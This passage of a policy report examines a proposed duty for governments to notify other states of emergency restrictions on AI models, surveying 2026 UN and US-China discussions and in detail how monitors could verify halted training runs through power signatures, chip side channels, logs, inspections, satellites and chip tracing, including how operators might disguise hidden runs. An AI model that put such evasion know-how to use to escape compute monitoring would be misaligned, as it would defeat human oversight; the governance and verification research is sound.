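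An AI version could use a list of perhaps fifty vetted specialists, with three appointed to review each notice. Nationals of the notifying state and anyone with a financial interest in the company or its competitors would be excluded. The three would read the sealed annex and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supported the order. The Secretary-General could appoint them without taking part in the judgement, which would mostly preserve his neutrality as depositary.

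Finding the specialists would be difficult, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. A government might also refuse to show intelligence to foreign specialists, who could then report only that they had seen too little to judge, although other governments would still learn something from that.

Review can also be too slow to affect a short order. At the pace of the Syrian investigation, reviewers would have given their opinion on the June order on 8 July, a week after users had regained access. Review would have more influence on a long order, particularly if the government had to respond to the opinion before renewing the order.

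### What leaders proposed in late 2026

The UN discussed AI safety repeatedly between September and November 2026, and several speakers wanted a system for reporting incidents. No published account of these meetings mentions a proposal for governments to also report their own emergency restrictions.

On 16 September, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A notice would make a pause less isolated, because other governments would know its terms. But a duty to notify that covered only government orders would not apply to the voluntary pauses he was discussing.

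A week later France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the proposals in some detail:

| Speaker | What he proposed on 23 September | What a notice of restrictions would add |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | What the government did about the incident |
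| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | The order's scope, reasons and end date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Systems for verifying states' commitments; notification of incidents significant to global security | Orders that break no commitment and follow no incident |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for disclosing incidents; possible mandatory sharing of full records of agents' actions | The government's own decisions |

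Altman's secure channels would be the most useful starting point for a sealed annex, because he wanted critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to have access as well as governments. Amodei's proposal is the closest to a complete system, since it combines notification with verification. But it would not have covered the June order against his own company, because no reported incident preceded that order.

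Governments do not yet have a regular way to share information even about AI incidents. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed at a press conference in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

#### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

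Guterres's proposed framework includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Negotiators could add notices of restrictions to the transparency requirements, which might be easier than writing a separate treaty. However, they would have to extend oversight to the governments that restrict AI models, because Guterres applied it only to the models.

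The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is even further from a duty to notify. Xinhua describes it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an outcome. Such investment could still help countries respond to notices if some of it paid for incident teams in those that have none.

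When asked, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models, and that this should be a condition of the sale. With this different kind of emergency restriction, only people in Barbados would lose access, so a duty based on harm to foreign users would not apply. But other countries using the same model might face the same danger, so the danger would still be worth reporting.

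Guterres returned to the subject at the Security Council the next day. He wanted governments to use the Panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common safety baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common methods would give reviewers a standard for judging an order. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to finish the work. The UN had not yet chosen a successor when AFP reported on the summit.

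### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes the kind of system Guterres wants. At the September Council meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

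American practice has been less consistent. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg telling a summit in Washington on 25 June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was then in its second week. The administration objects more clearly to foreign control over its restrictions than to restrictions themselves. A duty to inform would leave Washington in control of them, so the administration might accept it more readily than an international review.

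China is more favourable to a role for the UN. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it called for shared global governance at the Council meeting. This does not show that Beijing would explain an order against one of its own companies. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia's representative said states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and consensus-based. A panel of independent experts would fit poorly with that position.

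US and Chinese officials discussed giving each other early warning of threats before their countries agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers only to incidents, without defining them or mentioning restrictions.

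A direct channel between two governments could protect secrets better than a notice sent to 193 governments. But it would have done little in June, because it did not include the European users and governments that lost access. Those governments would also need a public notice.

If the United States refused to send that notice to the UN, the parties could appoint governments as depositaries instead. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has three: the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. An AI agreement could appoint the United States, China and a smaller country that both accept, and let each party file with any of them. The government that received a notice would have to circulate it within the same deadline, even if it contained criticism of that government's own companies.

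## What could monitors check?

Other governments could check much of an AI notice with documents and ordinary tests. They could also confirm that a data centre had shut down completely, if its owner let inspectors in. But nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm that a company has stopped training a model in a data centre it still uses to serve customers, and no technical measurement can show whether the danger justified the order.

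| Claim in the notice | Evidence that would test it | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, scope, dates and renewal | The order, the law and later notices | Yes, if the government releases the order |
| Users have lost access | Test accounts in several countries | Yes, for a public service |
| The danger was real | Repeated tests of the model and its competitors | Partly, with access to the model |
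| The measure was proportionate | Expert judgement | Only as an opinion |
| A data centre has shut down | Inspection, cameras and power readings | Yes, with access to the site |
| Training has stopped but other work continues | Workload checks, logs and interviews | Not reliably |
| Nobody is continuing the run elsewhere | Satellite images, chip inventories and intelligence | Only for large sites |
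| Nobody is using downloaded copies | None that works at scale | No |

Research on AI verification has mostly focused on AI systems. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which defines verification as independently attesting to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether its safety testing was adequate. A notice also contains claims about a government's conduct, and some of those are much easier to check.

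### Documents and outside tests

A copy of the order would show its legal basis, scope and start date. Monitors could compare it with the published law, and with later notices to see whether the government renewed it on time. These checks would cost little and need no new technology, but they depend on the government releasing the text, and the June directive was confidential. Monitors also couldn't tell from the order alone whether the company had followed it.

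Testers could check whether a public model is still available by opening accounts in several countries and sending requests at regular intervals. They would have seen Fable 5 disappear on 12 June and return on 1 July. They would probably have missed the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, because only approved organisations regained access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies other limits of testing from outside. Testers can't see non-public uses, such as a company running a model for its own research. A dishonest provider might recognise the testers and treat them differently. A model's answers also reveal little about how its developer trained it. Outside tests would therefore suit an order that only cut off public access, but the FRONTIER Act would also allow an order that banned internal use, which testers couldn't see.

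### Judging the danger

Experts could test part of the claim that a model was dangerous. In June they could have tried the reported jailbreak on Fable 5 and on competing models, which would have helped resolve the disagreement between Anthropic and the government. They would have needed the model and safeguards in use on 12 June, since a developer can change both afterwards.

A developer may be unwilling to hand over its model for such tests. Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, might solve this. The developer and the testers each supply encrypted data that only an agreed program can use, and they receive only the results. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They also expect that determined attackers could break current versions, so a developer might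 still refuse.

Even good test results would not show that an order was proportionate. Reviewers would have to weigh the likelihood and severity of an attack against the harm to users who lost access, and ask whether a narrower order would have worked. Baker and colleagues point to a similar gap in AI rules generally, where monitors might confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer. Two competent panels could examine the same evidence and disagree about the order, so reviewers should publish their test results separately from their opinion of the order.

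### How long a training run takes

Monitors need to know how quickly a developer could finish a training run, because this determines how often they have to check. They can estimate the time as follows:

days of training = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and has 100,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations per second. If the developer achieves 40 per cent of that top speed in practice (the utilisation), the chips together perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in the 86,400 seconds of a day, so the run takes about 29 days.

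These chips are roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures data centre capacity in H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents set the world record for capacity in September 2024, and the record has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs about 140 megawatts. That is about 15 per cent of Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which was then the largest operating. By November, New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

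Newer chips shorten the run considerably. The chip counts in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one Nvidia B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 112,400 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

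| Hardware, at 40% utilisation | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second | 100,000 | 29 | 140 MW |
| All of Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 36 | 170 MW |
| 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips | 250,000 | 12 | About 200 MW |
| All of Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million | 2.5 | 946 MW |

The last three rows are approximate. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at one type of arithmetic, and developers may train with another. The power figure for the B200 assumes the same ratio of power to computing capacity as Colossus 2.

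An inspector who visited once a month could miss an entire run on 100,000 B200s. If Colossus 2 used all its chips, it could complete about four-fifths of the same run before the proposed 48-hour deadline for a first notice. A run that was nearly complete when the government ordered a halt could finish before the notice was due. Monitors would therefore need equipment already in place and recording when the order took effect.

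### Why total power use is not enough

A power meter alone may not show whether training has halted. Training uses a lot of electricity, but serving customers uses the same chips and much of the same power. For example, a data centre drawing 800 megawatts might use 140 for a training run and the rest to serve customers.

| What happens | Training | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 140 MW | 660 MW | 800 MW |
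| Training stops and its chips go idle | Near 0 | 660 MW | About 660 MW |
| Training stops and its chips serve customers | 0 | Up to 800 MW | Up to 800 MW |
| Training continues and customer demand falls | 140 MW | 520 MW | 660 MW |

If total power use fell to 660 megawatts, monitors couldn't tell whether the company had halted the run or customer demand had dropped overnight. A company that obeyed the order and used the freed chips to serve customers might show no drop.

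The pattern of a site's power use is more informative than the total. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power and then slow down together while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't share a rhythm like this.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations of a whole-facility power meter, it detected nearly all training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Some hidden runs could escape short checks, but a full day of monitoring caught most of them, and the most effective disguise required much more compute. The test used no data from real data centres, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

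Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models absent from its training data. Disguising the work in some ways made detection harder, but an additional test recovered most of the loss.

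In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. This caught almost all the hidden training in the experiment. But if the operator tampered with the reference recordings, the monitor could miss training without raising any alarm.

Each of these two experiments used a single chip, but a frontier training run may use 100,000 or more. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring could require a device for almost every chip. Monitors would also need physical access to install the devices and protect them from tampering.

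An order that halts training but allows service to continue requires a fairly narrow check. Monitors would confirm that chips run only permitted, finished models, which Lui (2026) calls "inference-only verification" in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. They would not have to measure how much training had taken place, because any training would break the order. Lui says a limit that permits some training is arguably harder to check, but warns against putting all or most effort into inference-only verification.

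### Logs and workload checks

Power readings may show that a chip is training something, but not which model. Logs could identify the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run had produced each snapshot. If a government had ordered that run to stop, a later snapshot could show that it had continued.

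An ordinary software log is weak evidence because the company controls the software that writes it. Security features built into the chips could make logs more trustworthy and give monitors the most detailed view. But Baker and colleagues describe unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and companies might have to replace chips that lack adequate protection.

Baker and colleagues also consider devices outside the chips. Some could record a sample of the data that chips exchange over the network. Separate computers that both sides trust could rerun random parts of the declared work and check whether they get the same results. If the declared work accounted for much less computation than the chips had performed, the company would have to explain the difference.

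*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a whole group of chips and the outside world, so monitors would need to install equipment in fewer places. The recordings would provide raw evidence for later checks, but would not by themselves prove that the company had complied.

Audited company reports on compute use would be less intrusive. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. If this reporting began before an emergency, auditors would have a baseline for checking whether the share used for AI research fell after an order. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching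 off the chips would need such disclosures.

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres but might be able to within a few years of serious effort. They were less confident about agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies, which they rated as unverifiable at the time and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort. They thought engineers might build and install external monitoring devices in as little as several months, because the devices do not require the most advanced chip factories.

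Experiments have advanced since then, but the equipment is not in general use. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on the technology in August 2026. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the research in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy, and that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

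Monitoring also requires political support. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes that key decision-makers are committed to international cooperation. A government that agreed only to send notices might not let foreign monitors attach devices to its companies' chips.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors could confirm a complete shutdown with existing methods. They could check that the chips had no power, seal the equipment and install cameras that would show signs of tampering. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point.

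*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now and notes the International Atomic Energy Agency's long experience with it. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A developer can also save its progress and resume training later, so a single visit would prove only that the chips were off that day.

Shutting down a whole site is an expensive way to prove that one training run has stopped. In the example above, the company would have to switch off 800 megawatts of equipment to convince monitors that the 140 megawatts used for the training run were off. Customers abroad would lose services that the order was not meant to affect. A developer could limit the disruption by keeping its training chips in a separate building with its own power supply.

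Governments would need to agree before an emergency on what foreign inspectors could see. The June order lasted only 18 days, and inspectors might have spent much of that time negotiating access. Domestic officials could arrive sooner, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to confirm that a shutdown had happened. They could attach the result to a notice, but other governments would still have to decide whether to trust those officials.

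### Interviews and whistleblowers

Monitors could talk to employees without waiting for new technology. Training a frontier model has usually involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A company that secretly continued a training run would have to keep many of its staff quiet.

A formal whistleblower programme could give employees regular meetings with monitors, let them report anonymously and offer rewards. Monitors could also interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. To protect trade secrets, they would ask only agreed questions, such as whether a particular run had resumed. Both methods have precedents in other fields, but their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

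Automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses. Quartz (2026) reports that Claude accounts for more than 80 per cent of the code contributed to Anthropic's codebase. Training runs may involve fewer people as AI takes over more of the work, though that figure does not measure how many people a run needs. Anthropic has said that a credible slowdown would require leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

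### Finding other data centres

A company could obey an order at one data centre and continue the run at another. To rule this out, monitors would need to know where the relevant chips are.

Satellite imagery is the most mature way to find large sites, and governments can use it without the other country's permission. Analysts look for cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this threshold on a single study, and more effort might reveal smaller sites. Below about 10 megawatts, the cooling equipment begins to look like a hospital's or hotel's. Larger sites could also escape notice if a government hid them.

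A 140-megawatt run on one site would be well above the threshold. But satellite images that show a data centre exists don't show what its chips are doing or give a precise measure of its power capacity. Epoch AI combines images with permits and company documents, and says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. The gap between those figures is more than four times the power use of the whole training run. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, among methods they consider too limited in scope or too easy to evade to verify compliance alone.

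If the utility cooperates, electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but not whether it comes from AI, because cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chemical plants have similar patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, many of which do work other than AI. Investigators could compare power records with satellite images or construction permits to narrow down the candidate sites.

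Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and the memory they need, so monitors could inventory new chips at the factory and track them to registered data centres. Inspectors could then visit a sample of sites to check that the chips were where their owners had declared them to be.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Monitors may also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

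### Undeclared chips

Smuggling can leave large gaps in an inventory of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity.

Less than a sixth of that median would be enough for the 29-day run if someone assembled the chips in one place. Any single project could probably use only part of the total, because many vendors sold chips in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand.

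For its estimate, Epoch AI used indictments and news reports to work out how many chips had left legal supply chains, and reporting on Chinese vendors to work out how many were for sale. In one case, journalists found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and courts have not tested many of the allegations in the study. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

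Trade records also suggest large hidden flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia, among other routes.

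The US government has strong reasons to investigate these violations of existing export law. An international body that relied on governments to declare their chips would probably have an even less complete inventory. It could still say with some confidence that a named data centre had stopped a run, but it could not rule out a smaller run elsewhere.

### Research and downloaded models

An order to halt AI development might also cover research into better training methods. Some experiments need few chips, and a researcher can develop an idea without any. Baker and colleagues limit their verification methods to computation that would occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking smaller projects would intrude on many more people.

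*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and intelligence gathering. Scher notes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Several would depend on national authorities, since a foreign monitor could not issue a search warrant. A government could therefore offer much better evidence that it had halted a named training run than that it had halted a field of research.

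Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run it on their own hardware. Monitors could check that the official download page had disappeared and that large hosting companies had stopped offering the model. They could not find every private copy, and running one for a few users takes too little compute for data-centre monitoring to detect. A government could truthfully report that it had ordered named distributors to stop offering the model, but not that nobody was still using it.

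## Would governments comply?

Governments would probably report orders that outsiders can already see, such as the withdrawal of a public model. They would have less reason to report a halted training run unless they expected rivals to halt theirs too. The record of older notification duties is discouraging. About one in eight ICCPR parties derogated over COVID-19, and many governments restricted travel without giving a health justification. No government has ever been required to notify other countries of an AI restriction, so any forecast has to be based on incentives.

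### What a government gains and loses

By the time a notice is due, the government has already issued its order and accepted the consequences of stopping the model. It then only has to decide whether telling other countries would leave it better or worse off.

Notifying other governments could make the order look more legitimate. The European Commission complained about the June directive within two days, when the only detailed account of the danger came from Anthropic. An official explanation would have given American diplomats something to defend, even if it did not satisfy the Commission.

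A government may also protect itself by warning others. If foreign banks use a model with the same flaw, an attack on them could spread to banks at home. If an AI agent malfunctions and breaks into foreign computers, a prompt warning could also prevent the dangerous mistake of treating the break-in as a deliberate attack by the agent's home country.

A government would gain most if rivals matched its restriction. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A notice could help a little, because a government that has halted a run could use it to show others what it has done and ask them to do the same.

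The government also has to reveal a weakness, which counts against these gains. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could disclose less for that reason, and American officials could do the same if they think Beijing gains similar insight.

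The government also exposes itself to criticism, because foreign experts can look for errors in its reasons. The notice may help rival developers too. If it gives an end date for a halt in training, they learn how long they have to catch up.

### The choice as a simple condition

These considerations can be put into a simple condition. A government files when:

p × M + B > D

Here *p* is the chance that the notice leads to matching action, *M* is the value of that action to the government, *B* is the value of the other benefits, and *D* is what the government loses by disclosing. The condition is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI notice.

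Suppose *M* is 100, *B* is 2 and *D* is 8. The other benefits fall 6 short of the harm from disclosure, so the government files if the expected benefit of matching is more than 6, which requires *p* to be above 6 per cent.

That test looks easy to pass only because the example makes matching so valuable. If *M* were 10, *p* would have to exceed 60 per cent. The chance also has to exclude anything rivals would have done without the notice. If rivals had read about the order in the press and decided to copy it, the government would gain nothing extra by filing.

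A penalty for failing to notify would give a government another reason to file. Let *F* be the penalty and *q* the chance that others discover the missing notice. The government then files when p × M + B + q × F is greater than D.

| Situation | M | B | D | q × F | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6% |
| Matching is worth less | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 60% |
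| The notice exposes a serious weakness | 100 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 38% |
| Penalty of 10, 10% chance of discovery | 100 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5% |
| Penalty of 10, 90% chance of discovery | 100 | 2 | 8 | 9 | No matching needed |
| Confidential notice to one rival | 50 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |

The penalty works well for a visible order like the one in June but does little for a secret halt in training. If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 60 before a government filed without any hope of matching. Penalties are therefore weakest for the orders that other governments are least likely to discover.

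It is also hard to find a penalty that governments would impose. They could stop sending notices to a state that had failed to file one. But if the next notice concerned a flaw in a model used worldwide, withholding it could leave their citizens exposed to attacks launched from the excluded country. A milder penalty would be the rule from the Nicaragua case, under which a state's failure to report weakens its later claim.

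A confidential channel reduces the government's loss from disclosure, from 8 to 3 in the example. Although the government gives up some public legitimacy, and matching is worth less because only one rival hears of the order, the required chance falls to 4 per cent. If secrecy reduced the value of matching to 20, however, the required chance would rise to 10 per cent, and the government would be less likely to file than in the starting example.

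Sometimes a government would not want others to match its order. If foreign governments had copied the form of the June directive, they would have cut Americans off from foreign models. Washington would instead have wanted them to check their models for the same flaw. That is a much smaller request than a halt in development, and it would probably bring a smaller benefit.

### How much depends on matching

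The best available figures on a pause by one developer come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next main training run would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this postponement.

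Two or three days is about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. Competitors who kept working explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic also continued its own research during the delay and could use any improved methods when training began. The estimate therefore combines the effect of acting alone with the effect of stopping only one part of the work.

The design of a restriction matters. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that it began in January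 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

A larger restriction could have a larger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting AI capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That figure can't be compared directly with the two or three days, because the restrictions and outcomes differ.

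To isolate the effect of matching, a modeller would have to simulate the same pause twice, once for a single company and once for all its rivals as well. Suppose the pause gained three days of delay in the first case and 20 in the second. Matching would then add 17 days. A government that considered the net harm of disclosure equal to losing one day of delay would file a notice if it thought the chance of matching was above about 6 per cent. If the common pause gained only five days, matching would add two, and the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. The AI Futures Project's published estimate is compatible with either result.

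The length of the restriction matters too. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The United States could halt a run for six weeks and probably keep its lead over China, but a year-long halt might end it. Washington would therefore care much more about whether China matched the longer halt.

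A US restriction may bring some of its benefit without China's agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and could also steal American algorithms. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This strengthens the case for a US restriction but weakens the incentive to notify, since China would slow down somewhat with or without a notice. Lifland still considers international coordination necessary, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is nowhere near that long.

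Rivals also have to believe the notice. Larsen and Dean expect audited compute reports to make a company's slowdown credible to its competitors. A government could attach such a report to its notice to make rivals more likely to match its restrictions. Without one, a rival might suspect that the halt was a trick.

### Objections to the duty

A government might use a notice to disguise protectionism. It could ban a foreign chatbot on safety grounds, leave a domestic one with the same flaw online, and cite its prompt notice as proof of good faith. Trade and AI safety are already hard to separate. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China and the United States held their first AI dialogue within economic and trade consultations where they were also negotiating tariff cuts.

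The rules could reduce this risk by stating that filing a notice is not evidence that the order was justified. They could also require the government to report whether it tested domestic models for the same danger. A dishonest government could still lie, but the foreign company would have a specific claim to challenge. Without a notice, the company might have to guess why it had lost the market. This safeguard would work well only if someone independent reviewed the claim.

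A more serious problem is that the most powerful states may stay out. A system that included every country except the United States would have missed the June directive. Other governments could still report withdrawals from their own markets, which would help their neighbours. But they could not report a halt in an American or Chinese training run, because they would not have ordered it and might not know about it. The system would then be useful in some consumer protection cases but would give little warning about frontier AI.

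Compliance is also difficult because companies hold most of the facts. In June, the alleged jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, and Anthropic had the model and the test results. A foreign ministry can report its government's orders without help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to explain a technical flaw.

Domestic law could fill that gap. Amodei has proposed that companies disclose serious incidents and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports both ideas. Evaluators already inside the company could prepare much of the ten-day report proposed earlier.

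Finally, filing might slow an urgent order. The notice is due only after the order takes effect, so the paperwork itself need not cause delay, but cautious lawyers might hold back the order until they have reasons they can defend abroad. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models, but through a defined process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that it can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

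The first notice should let a government admit uncertainty. Officials could write that they have one credible report of a dangerous flaw and are still testing it. The rules should also not penalize a government for an honest early mistake, provided it corrects the mistake in the fuller report. Preparing the notice could still delay the restrictions, and an hour could matter if a model were already attacking computer networks. In that case the government should act first and send even the first notice afterwards.

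### The latest on US-China AI talks

The United States and China, the two governments whose matching would matter most, have only recently resumed official talks on AI. They met in Geneva in May 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander describe the delegations as mismatched, with technical experts leading the American side and political and foreign policy officials leading the Chinese side. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that they then went more than two years without another official dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one in Beijing in May 2026.

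On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments had agreed to create the alert channel and to hold another round of talks in November.

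On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models and the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the same report in ChinaTechNews adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president with that view might accept an alert about someone else's accident more readily than a duty to explain his own orders.

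A week after Bessent's speech, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), which does not mention the channel. It is unclear whether officials held the planned November round separately or whether the channel is working yet.

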